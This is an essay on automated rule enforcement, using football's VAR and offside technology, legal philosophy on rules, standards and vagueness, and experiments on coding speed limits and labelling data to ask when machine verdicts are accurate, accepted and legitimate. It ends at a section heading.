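# Delegating rule enforcement to automated systems: procedural justice, contestability and the human in the loop

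## Rules, standards and the ways a machine can enforce them

Automated adjudication is the use of a machine to decide whether someone has broken a norm, whether or not a person checks the verdict afterwards. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Electronic systems also call lines in tennis and judge pitches in baseball, and public agencies use software to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when such a verdict should bind the person it concerns. Much depends on what kind of norm the machine applies and how much of the enforcement it takes over.

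A penalty at the 2026 men's football World Cup raised both matters at once. On 13 June, Switzerland played Qatar in Santa Clara, California. According to the Bundesliga's match report, the Swiss midfielder Remo Freuler lifted the ball over the onrushing Qatari goalkeeper, Mahmoud Abunada, who ran into him and received a yellow card. Switzerland scored the penalty and the match finished 1–1. Replays seemed to show Freuler offside before the collision. According to Sports Illustrated's *FIFA Facing Further Scrutiny After Familiar Controversy*, viewers saw no graphic that might have settled the question. FIFA, football's world governing body, later blamed a technical outage and stood by the decision. The lines used by the video assistant referee (VAR), an off-field official who checks replays, had not shown Freuler offside.

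Whether Freuler was offside and whether Abunada's challenge was careless are decided under different kinds of rule. The English Football Association's *Law 11*, on offside, counts only a player's head, body and feet. The player is in an offside position if any part of these is beyond the halfway line and closer to the opposing team's goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Knowing where everyone stood at the moment of the pass is enough to settle this. The FA's *Law 12*, on fouls, makes a challenge a foul if the referee considers it careless, reckless or excessively forceful, and defines "careless" as showing a lack of attention or consideration. Even with a complete record of every limb's position during the collision, someone would still have to judge how much consideration a goalkeeper owes an attacker bearing down on him.

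The two answers also interact. Under Law 11, if a player in an offside position is already playing the ball when an opponent fouls him, the referee penalises the offside instead, because it came first. Freuler had already played the ball, so a few centimetres of offside would have cancelled the penalty, however bad the challenge.

Sky Sports called the challenge a clear foul, but the television pundits were angry about the offside, even though offside is defined more exactly than a foul. A loosely worded norm can be easy to apply in some cases, and a precise one can be hard to apply when the evidence is poor or withheld.

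### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a norm like the one on offside position a rule, and one like that on careless challenges a standard. A rule attaches a consequence to a fact fixed in advance. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they went faster than 65. A standard leaves the decider to fill in part of its content when applying it. The usual example is negligence, which in many countries means failing to act as a reasonable person would. Zglinski (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and the Video Assistant Referee in Football*, points out that no one simple fact can settle that. A judge has to weigh factors such as the precautions taken, what was foreseeable and the harm done.

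In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to something that has already happened. A speed limit of 65 is fixed before a driver sets out, but how much care the driver owed on an icy bend becomes definite only when a court rules on it. Kaplow treats the complexity of a norm as a separate question. The offside law is at its core a rule but runs to dozens of clauses, while "drive carefully" is a standard two words long.

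Timing decides who pays for what. Rules typically cost more to create, since the lawmaker has to settle everything beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for adjudicators. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s each time, with R larger than S and s larger than r. After n applications the rule is the cheaper of the two if

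R + nr < S + ns, that is, if n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If the rule takes 1,000 more hours to draft than the standard and saves half an hour per case, it makes up the extra drafting time after 2,000 cases. Norms that apply to the same sort of conduct thousands of times a day, such as traffic laws, are therefore good candidates for rules. A speed camera lowers r, so the rule makes up its drafting time after fewer cases, though the work of building and testing the camera counts against that saving. A machine that applied standards with little effort would lower s and weaken the case for having a rule.

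The inequality does not account for mistakes. A speed limit of 65 catches a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. Rules are over- and under-inclusive because rule-makers must choose the trigger before they see the cases. A standard lets the decision-maker consider the fog, but drivers are less sure what is allowed. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules, at least where the rule's content is good.

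Most norms lie somewhere between the two, and Zglinski treats rules and standards as the ends of a sliding scale. Rules acquire exceptions that call for judgement: punching someone is illegal, unless in self-defence. Standards acquire fixed points. Football has long punished "unsporting behaviour", which nobody has ever fully defined, but an amendment made taking off one's shirt to celebrate a goal a yellow-card offence, whatever the player's motive. Even offside is a mixture. Being in an offside position is no offence until the player becomes involved in play, and one way of doing so is to make an obvious action that "clearly impacts" an opponent's ability to play the ball. A system that measured positions perfectly would have nothing to contribute on what counts as obvious. (Philosophers of law add that the plainest rule has an "open texture", since cases turn up that its words never settled.)

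In law, precedent gradually turns standards into rules. Once a supreme court holds that crossing the street without looking is negligent, later courts follow. Football has no such mechanism, and formally a referee does not have to follow even a decision from earlier in the same match. As a result, referees disagree widely. Zglinski cites a 2019 study by Samuel and colleagues in which fewer than 63% of experienced referees agreed on whether a challenge was a foul, and only 26% on whether it deserved a yellow or a red card.

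### The steps of enforcement

Enforcing a norm of either kind involves separate tasks:

1. detecting an event that may be a breach;
2. establishing the facts;
3. classifying those facts under the norm;
4. choosing a sanction;
5. hearing a challenge from the person judged.

Each task on the list can be given to a machine while people keep the others. The tasks are easy to mistake for a single act when one person does most of them in a few seconds, as a referee does when spotting a trip, blowing the whistle and showing a card.

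Detection is the most common candidate for automation. The offside system at the 2026 World Cup sent an audio alert to the assistant referee when a player was more than 10 centimetres offside. For fact-finding, FIFA had put a sensor inside the ball. Goal-line technology also handles classification. A goal is by definition the whole ball crossing the line, so a system that has established that fact has also applied the rule. Choosing a sanction is easy to automate where the norm ties a fixed penalty to each grade of offence, as with a £100 speeding fine. Law 12 appears to do the same, with no card for a careless challenge, a yellow for a reckless one and a red for excessive force. But it also prescribes a yellow card for a player who concedes a penalty by denying an obvious scoring chance while trying to play the ball. Abunada's card could have been given on either ground, so a machine choosing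 the sanction would have needed more than the grade of the foul. For hearing challenges, eBay and PayPal have built tools that resolve customers' complaints with no employee directly involved, although a complaint about a seller is quite different from an appeal against a verdict.

Errors can arise when one task hands over to the next. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that decided which sick or disabled people should have a publicly funded carer. A human assessor collected the facts, and software classified each case. The form included a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. The entry was true, and the software may have applied its criteria exactly as written.

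How much the technology helps depends on the task. Before the VAR was introduced, studies found that between 11% and 26% of offside calls were wrong. Zglinski, writing after about three seasons of the system, found that mistakes about clear offsides had essentially disappeared, while disputes over penalties were as common as before or more so. Zglinski attributes this to the VAR having a better view than the referee but no better judgement. Replays help establish facts, so they help with a foul only to the extent that the referee missed something. This explanation fits a decision in the round of 16 at the 2026 World Cup, when officials cancelled an Egyptian goal against Argentina because an Egyptian player had stepped on an opponent's foot earlier in the move, more than 80 metres from the goal. Western News' *World Cup video review controversies show why human referees still matter* (2026)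 reports that two former referees disagreed about whether the step was still part of the same attack, though neither disputed that it happened. FIFA sets no limit on how long an attack can last or how much distance it can cover.

### Who has the last word

A machine can perform one of these tasks without authority over the outcome. Authority depends on whose decision takes effect and who may change it.

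In some systems the machine decides alone. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of employers who set minimum qualifications for a job and have software reject every applicant who lacks them. Nobody looks at the individual application before the rejection goes out.

In others, the machine advises a human. The offside alert, for example, prompts the assistant referee, who raises the flag. Football's lawmaking body, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), lets competitions use technology "to assist the referee in making or changing decisions" (*Law changes 2026/27*, 2026), which leaves the decisions with the referee.

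A human may also review the machine's output, which stands unless someone overturns it. British courts were in that position when the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers over shortfalls in accounts kept by the Horizon computer system. The law presumed that a computer was working properly until someone produced evidence that it was not. The software was flawed, and over some twenty years courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud. The machine made only a finding of fact and people reached the verdicts, but the courts began by presuming that the finding was correct.

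Finally, a machine may review a human's decision. Late in Croatia's match against Portugal at the 2026 World Cup, Joško Gvardiol scored what looked like the equaliser, and the on-field officials gave the goal. Smith's *How Croatia’s World Cup equaliser against Portugal was ruled out by VAR* describes how the VAR then prompted the referee to review a possible offside. The goal was disallowed, and Croatia went out. Press Association's *Fifa says ‘heartbeat graphic’ from data inside ball got Croatia VAR call correct* attributes the reversal to the sensor in the ball. The sensor only supplied data, though, and two people, the VAR and the referee, were still involved in turning that data into a decision.

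An official who formally only advises can come close to making the decision if the advice is almost always followed. In the 2017/18 Bundesliga season, VARs advised referees to look again at 50 decisions, and the referees changed 48 of them. Referees changed 82% of such decisions at the 2018 World Cup and 68% in Portugal's top league. These figures alone do not prove that referees were deferring to the VAR, since a VAR who steps in only for obvious errors should be right nearly every time. But Zglinski also cites preliminary evidence that referees find it hard to go against the VAR in front of a full stadium.

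### Accuracy, acceptance and legitimacy

People arguing about automated verdicts often confuse three questions: whether the verdict is accurate, whether people accept it, and whether it is legitimate. A verdict is accurate if it matches what the norm requires given the true facts, and legitimate if the decider has a right to have it treated as binding.

The VAR has done well on accuracy. Western News cites a 2021 study of 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which referees made the correct call 92.1% of the time, and 98.3% after the VAR had intervened. These figures assume that each call has a correct answer. An offside call does, at least in principle. But experienced referees split on careless challenges in the study by Samuel and colleagues, and such calls can hardly be checked against anything except the opinion of other referees.

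Greater accuracy has not made VAR more accepted. *At the World Cup, has 'VAR' gone too far?* (Garsd, 2026) describes a system that fans and teams once loved and many now despise. In the Swiss match, FIFA may well have been right about the offside. But it took more than four hours to release any evidence, and the BBC report carried in The Financial Express' *Was Remo Freuler offside?* (2026) described the two still images as unconvincing. The former England defender Gary Neville had said on air that it was offside in his eyes until FIFA proved otherwise. He was objecting to being asked to take the decision on trust, and that objection holds even if the decision was correct.

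Legitimacy is different from acceptance, though writers on the subject easily confuse the two. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that institutions need people to believe they are broadly in line with social values, which concerns acceptance. But the chapter defines its topic as whether automating a given decision is morally justifiable at all, and a popular practice can be unjustifiable. Accuracy does not make a practice justifiable either. The chapter gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Even if a camera sorted the shoes without error, the runners left out would have no good reason to put up with the result. Conversely, when a referee misjudges an offside in good faith, both teams must still play on under the inaccurate verdict.

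Theories of legitimacy differ over where the right to bind people comes from, but in football the written laws partly settle the question. Law 12 makes a challenge a foul if it is "considered by the referee" to be careless. Unless IFAB rewrote the law, even a machine that predicted referees' opinions perfectly could not award a free kick for such a challenge, because the offence includes the referee's own judgement.

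## What makes a rule vague, and what happens when it is written as code

Even if a challenge is a foul only when the referee considers it careless, the referee can still be wrong about whether it was careless. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the general argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using an imaginary game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, and people start to say that the score is what the scorer says it is. Hart thought this was true only in the sense that no player can overturn the scorer's ruling. The scorer is still trying to apply the same rule the players applied before, and may fail. Hart contrasted this with a game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the scorer picks the score. In that game the scorer could never make a mistake, and a player who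 said "we're winning" would only be predicting the scorer's next announcement.

A football referee's decision is final, but football is not a game of "scorer's discretion" because the referee still has to apply a rule. The referee decides whether a challenge was a foul by forming an opinion about whether it was careless. A referee who gave a foul because of the colour of a player's boots would have formed no such opinion. Zglinski describes a similar limit for handball. Defenders now block shots with their arms behind their backs, and no reasonable reading of the law would let a referee punish one for a touch in that position. Hart added that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer regularly ignored the rule, the players would at some point be playing a different game. The same holds for a machine whose decisions are final. Those decisions can still be wrong, as long as there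 is a rule to judge them against.

### Vehicles in the park

The wording of a rule does not settle every case, however. In a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules their open texture, a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

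Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot eliminate vagueness. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully worked out what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park for the sake of peace and quiet has probably never considered how much quiet it would give up so that children can drive electric toy cars there. Someone has to decide that when the first toy car arrives.

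Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that the meaning of words settles even the core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One was a passenger who had nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. The law seems aimed at the second man, though only the first was asleep. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule, even in an easy case, without some idea of what it is for.

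Frederick Schauer later defended Hart on this point. He argued that if people set a rule aside whenever its purpose favours a different result, they might as well apply the purpose directly, and the rule adds nothing. In his view the rule does cover the memorial truck and is over-inclusive, as rules often are. The dispute matters for automation because a program that matches facts to words will classify the dozing passenger as a violator every time. It matters somewhat less now that software can go beyond the words. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgements about violations track a rule's purpose as well as its text.

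### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing facts

A rule is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. Someone could weigh a child's scooter, time it over a hundred metres and read its manual without finding out whether it is a vehicle. The offside dispute in the Swiss match was different because the question had an answer, and viewers lacked only the picture that would have shown it. Better sensors can supply missing facts of that sort, but they cannot make a vague word precise.

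Generality is not vagueness either. "No animals" covers far more creatures than "no dogs", but that alone does not make it harder to apply.

An ambiguous provision has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examined one in Korean company law. A 2014 amendment let firms that had counted as small or medium enterprises under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018. On one reading, a firm still above the new size limits after that date got a further three years' grace, while on the other it lost the status at once. A programmer could easily code either. Bae compared both readings with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. The readings gave different answers for 189 annual statuses, and the companies' statements matched the reading without a grace period in 130 of them.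 This is decent evidence of how companies understood the law, though a court could still decide otherwise. A similar comparison could not fully settle the meaning of "vehicle", because there is no short list of meanings to choose from.

Lawmakers could avoid much vagueness by using numbers, but the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *The Value of Vagueness* that vague wording is sometimes better, because precision can itself be arbitrary. For example, a law might prohibit leaving a child alone in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. A ban on leaving any child under twelve alone would make it clearer to parents what is prohibited. But it would apply to the parent of a sensible eleven-year-old who goes to the corner shop, and not to one who leaves a frightened thirteen-year-old for a week. The vague version also leaves the decision to people who know more about the particular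 child than the legislature did. The parent has to consider beforehand how that child would cope, rather than only the child's age, and a court can examine the case afterwards.

The drawback is that some verdicts will lack a justification for falling where they do. In an earlier book, *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Endicott imagined a million people on trial under a British statute against raves, which applied to loud night-time music likely to cause serious distress to local residents. The first defendant's music was deafening, and each of the others played theirs imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The court must convict the first and acquit the last, but no two consecutive defendants differ enough to justify treating them differently. Wherever the convictions stop, the court can give no reason for stopping there. A program would also need a cutoff, and the programmer would have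 to choose it before hearing any of the music, which in Kaplow's terms turns a standard into a rule.

### Does the programmer make the rule?

These points support a common argument about automation:

1. A vague norm has borderline cases that neither its wording nor any further fact settles.
2. Anyone who must give a verdict in such a case has to add something to the norm.
3. Adding something to a norm is partly making it.
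4. A program contains a verdict for every case it can meet, so its author adds to the norm in advance.
5. Therefore, whoever writes the code for a vague norm partly makes that norm.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have rejected the opening premise, because he held that a legal system's principles, properly weighed, nearly always favour one side, so a judge in a hard case finds an answer rather than inventing one. Some philosophers of language, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that even a word like "loud" has a sharp boundary, though nobody can know where it is. Neither view helps the programmer much, because if a right answer exists but competent people cannot establish it, the programmer still has to choose a threshold without being able to show that it is right.

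*A decision-making simulator for soccer referees* (2019), by Samuel and colleagues, measured referees' accuracy. Twenty-two referees ran on a treadmill for an hour while watching match footage and calling their decisions aloud. They were right about 62.86% of careless fouls and 25.97% of yellow and red cards. These are the figures usually quoted for how often competent referees disagree, and Zglinski misreads them as rates of agreement.

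How often referees are right is weak evidence of how often they agree. When 63% of calls on a yes-or-no question are right, two referees picked at random will agree about 53% of the time if every incident splits referees in that proportion, but every time if they all make the same mistakes. Vagueness also can't explain all the errors. The same referees were right about only 73.81% of out-of-play decisions, where the only question is whether the ball has wholly crossed a line. Tiredness or a poor view could have caused those mistakes, and presumably some of the mistakes about fouls too. On cards, the referees did better with footage in its match context (28.91%) than with clips in mixed order (20.83%), which fits the idea that the right card depends partly on what has happened earlier in the game.

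Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare against, and for fouls that answer is somebody's opinion. BioMed Central's *When real-time looks more benign* (2018) describes an experiment on slow-motion replays in which two professional referees discussed each of 60 tackles until they agreed on the "correct" decision. They chose a yellow card for 36 and a red for 18. Eighty-eight elite referees then judged the clips and punished fouls more severely in slow motion than at normal speed, even though no part of the tackle was hidden from them. This supports the opening premise better than the treadmill figures do, because the verdicts varied with replay speed while the tackles stayed the same.

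A decision-maker might avoid adding anything to the norm by declining to decide. Software can do this by passing doubtful cases to a person, and some norms seem to require it. German hospitals must carry out a minimum number of certain procedures, but a hospital below the threshold may still keep its entitlement, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied only the threshold would have decided all of those cases wrongly, and Bae treats the clause about doubts as a place where coding should stop.

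If software refers doubtful cases to a person, somebody still has to tell it which cases are doubtful, and "doubtful" is vague too. Suppose a program for policing raves convicts above 90 decibels, acquits below 70 and refers everything in between. Its author has had to choose two cutoffs instead of one, though they probably do less harm than a single cutoff would, since most of the contestable cases now reach a person.

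The claim that officials who add to a norm are partly making it is weaker than it seems, at least when their decisions set no precedent. In the 2019/20 season, Bayern Munich's Jérôme Boateng blocked a Dortmund shot in the penalty area with an outstretched elbow, and the referee gave nothing. Five days later, Dortmund's Mats Hummels did much the same against Paderborn, and the referee gave a penalty. The video assistant referee did not intervene in either match. Neither decision bound later referees, so each settled one case without changing the handball law. A line of code would apply to both players and to every later defender until someone edited it. The argument would therefore be stronger if it dropped the general claim about applying vague norms and relied on a feature specific to code, that one person's choice governs every case.

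### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

The remaining premise concerns the program's author. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested it in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) using the speed limit, which is hardly vague. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, each working alone, write programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

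According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers assembled a realistic set of speed limits to go with them. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked and that the researchers also explained aloud.

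For this one drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the spread to the assumptions the programmers had to make, such as whether to punish every violation or to tolerate minor ones, as lawmakers presumably intended. They also had to decide whether consecutive readings above the limit were one offence or many. This question rarely mattered when an officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote one ticket.

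In an invented example, the speed limit is 30 miles per hour, the fine is £100 and the sensor takes one reading a second. A driver exceeds the limit for 40 seconds, peaking at 37, drops below it for two seconds, then exceeds it for another 5 seconds, peaking at 32. Ten minutes later the driver exceeds the limit again for 15 seconds, peaking at 33.

| What earns a ticket | Tickets | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
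| Every reading above 30 | 60 | £6,000 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 30 | 3 | £300 |
| Every run, after merging runs less than 5 seconds apart | 2 | £200 |
| Every merged run that peaks more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 | £100 |
| Every merged run that peaks more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 | £0 |

The five programs agree about the car's speed at every moment, but they are not equally defensible. If the sensor took ten readings a second, a program that tickets every reading would issue 600 tickets for the same drive, while the other totals would barely change. A driver's guilt cannot depend on the make of the sensor, so that program is mistaken in the way that Hart's scorer can be mistaken. But a bare speed limit gives no basis for choosing between two tickets and three. "Faster than 30" is incomplete, though not vague, and the programmer has to fill the gap. The argument's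 conclusion therefore applies more widely than its premises, since programmers may end up making rules even where the norm has no vague terms. The gap can also be intentional, as in baseball, where *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate difference between a clear rule and its automated enforcement.

Some of the students found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Officers in the United States usually allow drivers 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, according to Ars Technica. There is a practical case for some allowance, because the test car went over the limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could secretly exempt herself.

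Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote such laws on the unspoken assumption that officials would be lenient and would miss most offences. Enforcing the same words perfectly therefore makes the law harsher than legislators intended. They propose that whenever an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve human judgement and inefficiency at another. However, an officer's leniency may also be favouritism. A tolerance written into code applies equally to every driver, although drivers who learn of it will probably treat 35 as the new limit.

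The experiment does not show whether better-qualified authors would agree. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal language. When they worked independently, at most 10% of their terms and none of their rules matched exactly. Counting different expressions with the same meaning as matches raised the figures to about half of the terms but only 3% of the rules. Bae notes that the coders diverged unless they first agreed on the key terms. Whoever draws up the list of terms may therefore do much of the rule-making before coding begins.

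Adding legal expertise to a programming team does not guarantee that its code will follow the law. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had fifteen teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. Some of this is plain error, such as misreading a clear clause, which is different from making a rule by choosing a cut-off that the law leaves open. However, a person who receives the tool's advice cannot tell which has happened.

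So the argument holds in a modified form. Code that enforces a norm usually contains decisions that the norm left open, and they govern every case the code handles. But the programmer need not be the one who makes these decisions. Robohub reports the researchers' view that they need someone with rule-making authority, and a legislature could vote on a speeding tolerance or on how far apart two offences must be.

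### Learning a norm from examples

With machine learning, nobody has to write down a threshold. People label a large number of examples, and a model learns to reproduce their verdicts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that these verdicts depend on what people are asked, so machine learning may not avoid the argument.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 images or texts and had 20 online workers label each item in each of two conditions. In the first, workers did not see the rule and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of the three. In the second, workers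 read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The workers who only described the facts produced more violations, even though each rule prohibited only those three features and both methods should therefore have given the same result. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. The share of individual items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals whose features the workers disagreed about.

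Lack of context does not explain this. A significant gap remained even when the researchers told the fact-labellers, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. It also made no difference whether workers who judged violations gave their verdict before or after listing the features. The researchers suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Wrongly finding a violation could harm a dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog "large" only misdescribes it.

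Models trained on the factual labels were also more severe, finding more violations than human judges did. Training on the wrong kind of label reduced their accuracy as much as discarding between 50% and 95% of the training data would have. The workers evidently did not separate establishing facts from classifying them under a norm, although in theory these are distinct steps. An engineer who words the labelling question can therefore shift the line between legal and illegal without writing a threshold or intending to move the line. However, the codes were fictional and the workers were untrained and unaccountable, so the gap might be smaller or larger among referees or judges.

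Later work has mostly studied the effect indirectly. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that AI models acting as judges find a rule broken less often when they see it within a full set of rules than when they see it alone. This is further evidence that the way one poses the question affects the verdict, though it is a different gap, since the models were judging violations in both conditions. The bankruptcy tools that Escher and colleagues studied also erred towards strictness, but because of how the teams read the statute.

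### The handball law

Lawmakers can try to make the standard exact rather than leave such choices to referees or engineers. Football has tried this with handball. According to the writer Daisy Christodoulou, whose argument Econlib summarises, the handball law has grown from 11 words to 121 since VAR arrived, but decisions still vary from minute to minute within a match.

Some of the added wording does work as a rule. In 2019 IFAB ruled out any goal scored directly from an attacker's hand or arm, even if the touch was accidental, and Zglinski found that officials around the world quickly put this into practice. The rule is clear because it ignores intention, so a player can now lose a goal over an unavoidable touch. The 2019 version also cancelled goals that a teammate scored immediately after an accidental touch, but IFAB withdrew that part two years later.

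Other additions only exchanged one vague term for another. A defender commits an offence by touching the ball with an arm either deliberately or in a way that makes the body "unnaturally bigger". Deciding what is natural for a defender in mid-air takes at least as much judgement as deciding what is deliberate, and the elbow incidents involving Boateng and Hummels were cases of this kind. Some defenders hold their arms behind their backs, which is safe under any reading of the rule but hardly a natural way to defend.

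Christodoulou thinks the underlying mistake is to treat handball as a category when it is a matter of degree. She proposes showing fans, players and referees pairs of clips and asking which is more of a handball. Enough comparisons would produce a ranking, and an AI system trained on it could place new incidents for the referee. She says people marking essays agree more when they compare two pieces than when they score each against a checklist. A ranking might well have placed the two elbows side by side, which would have made Dortmund's supporters less angry. But it would not show where penalties begin. Someone would still have to choose that point, and the clips on either side of it would differ as little as neighbouring raves in Endicott's line of defendants.

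## Measuring an inexact line: offside, the strike zone and margins of error

Judging offside position should not require anyone to decide how far ahead is too far, because any lead counts. But applying the rule means locating two moving players at the instant a teammate touched the ball, and every instrument for doing so has limited resolution. Whoever builds the instrument must decide which instant counts as the touch and how to represent a shoulder as a point in space. Someone must also decide what happens when the measured gap is smaller than the likely error.

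### Twenty centimetres between frames

When the Premier League adopted VAR in 2019, its officials picked the moment of the pass from footage shot at 50 frames a second. Consecutive frames were 0.02 seconds apart. An attacker running at 10 metres a second therefore moved

10 m/s × 0.02 s = 0.2 m

or 20 cm, from one frame to the next. The first contact between boot and ball almost never coincides with a frame. If the official chooses the first frame that shows contact, the real moment came up to 0.02 seconds earlier, and the attacker has since run up to 20 cm nearer the goal. On average the frame is half an interval late, which adds about 10 cm to a sprinter's apparent lead. So the error does more than blur the picture: it counts against the attacker.

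In *This is not a penalty!*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2020) made the same calculation and got about a foot. He assumed that a fast footballer can cover that distance in a fiftieth of a second, which would mean running at 15 metres a second, faster than anyone ever has. Zglinski cites an estimate of 19 cm and thinks even this is too high for most incidents, because it assumes that one of the league's fastest players is running at full speed. Neither figure allows for the defender, who often steps up the pitch just before the pass to leave the attacker offside. If the attacker runs at 8 metres a second and the defender moves the other way at 4, the gap changes by 24 cm per frame, so a foot is high but not absurd.

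Officials have ruled players offside by distances much smaller than the reported margin of error. In August 2019 they disallowed a Manchester City goal because the system put Raheem Sterling 2.4 cm offside. The margin of error was 13 cm, according to a newspaper report that Collins cites.

People choosing the frame can also introduce errors. Researchers at the University of Bath found that people placed the moment of the pass 132 milliseconds too late on average, according to heise online's *EURO 2024*. A player running at 10 metres a second covers 1.32 metres in that time. A VAR stepping through the footage frame by frame should be much more accurate, but a difference of one frame can still cause a dispute. When Florian Wirtz scored for Liverpool at Fulham in January 2026, the VAR used the frame in which the passer first touched the ball. The broadcaster froze the picture one frame later,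 when Wirtz looked clearly offside. Fulham complained, according to the BBC's *No VAR error over Wirtz 'offside' goal, panel says*.

### What better sensors leave over

Newer systems have cut the timing error. According to the Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology*, several of the cameras the league has used since April 2025 run at 100 frames a second, which halves the error from 20 cm to 10 cm. FIFA, unlike the league, uses a sensor in the ball. At the 2026 World Cup, the sensor took 500 readings a second, which cuts the error to 2 cm.

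The cameras that follow the players can be slower than the sensor in the ball. At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA tracked up to 29 points on each player 50 times a second. Software can estimate where a runner was between two readings, because a body changes speed very little in a fiftieth of a second. If a runner accelerates at *a*, a straight line drawn between two readings *t* seconds apart is wrong by at most *at*²/8. With *a* at 10 metres per second squared and *t* at 0.02 seconds, that is half a millimetre. The error is larger for a swinging foot, which accelerates much harder. A fast sensor in the ball helps so much because a kick is sudden, and its exact moment can't be worked out from the readings before and after it.

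Most of the remaining error probably comes from locating the body. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) reports that, before the 2026 tournament, FIFA scanned every player in three dimensions and installed 16 tracking cameras in each stadium. The scans should help the software locate the surface of a shoulder and not just the joint inside it, but the software still has to recognise whose shoulder it is. heise online warns that such models can misplace a foot, or assign it to the wrong player, when players obscure one another, which is often the case in close offsides. *Quality evaluation of the Theia3D markerless motion capture system* (Bennetts, 2024) compared a different commercial tracker with a laboratory reference system and found an average position error of 19 cm. The error was small when one person moved alone and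 large in crowded play, where the tracker mixed players up. The study had only four participants and tested software not designed for offside, so the 19 cm figure can't be used to judge FIFA's accuracy, but crowding is likely to cause errors in any camera-based system.

Checking an offside system also requires a more accurate system to compare it with. Dunn (2021) tried high-speed cameras and found that they located markers on the body to within about 4 cm in three-quarters of offside events. Before the 2022 World Cup, researchers used 44 infrared cameras instead, and Victoria University's *VU research features in new World Cup offside technology* reports that FIFA's system proved accurate. The sub-millimetre precision mentioned there is that of the infrared cameras, not the offside system.

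FIFA accepts that certified equipment has some error. FIFA's *Testing criteria for semi-automated offside technology systems* requires separate checks on the offside lines, the ball tracking, the body tracking and the alerts. For the lines, FIFA's *VOL testing process* acknowledges a "(known) degree of error" and passes a system whose lines fall within tolerances set beforehand. When the Premier League wrote in 2025 that its offside calls that season had been judged 100 per cent correct, it can only have meant correct according to its own procedure.

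Suppose a system locates the foremost point of each player with a standard error of 3 cm, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed. The standard error of the gap between the players is then √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 cm. If nothing else favours either answer, an attacker measured at 2.4 cm offside really is offside with a probability of about 71%. At 5 cm the probability is 88%, and at 10 cm it is 99%. The offside law is exact, but it sets no minimum probability for disallowing a goal.

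### Justice or exactness

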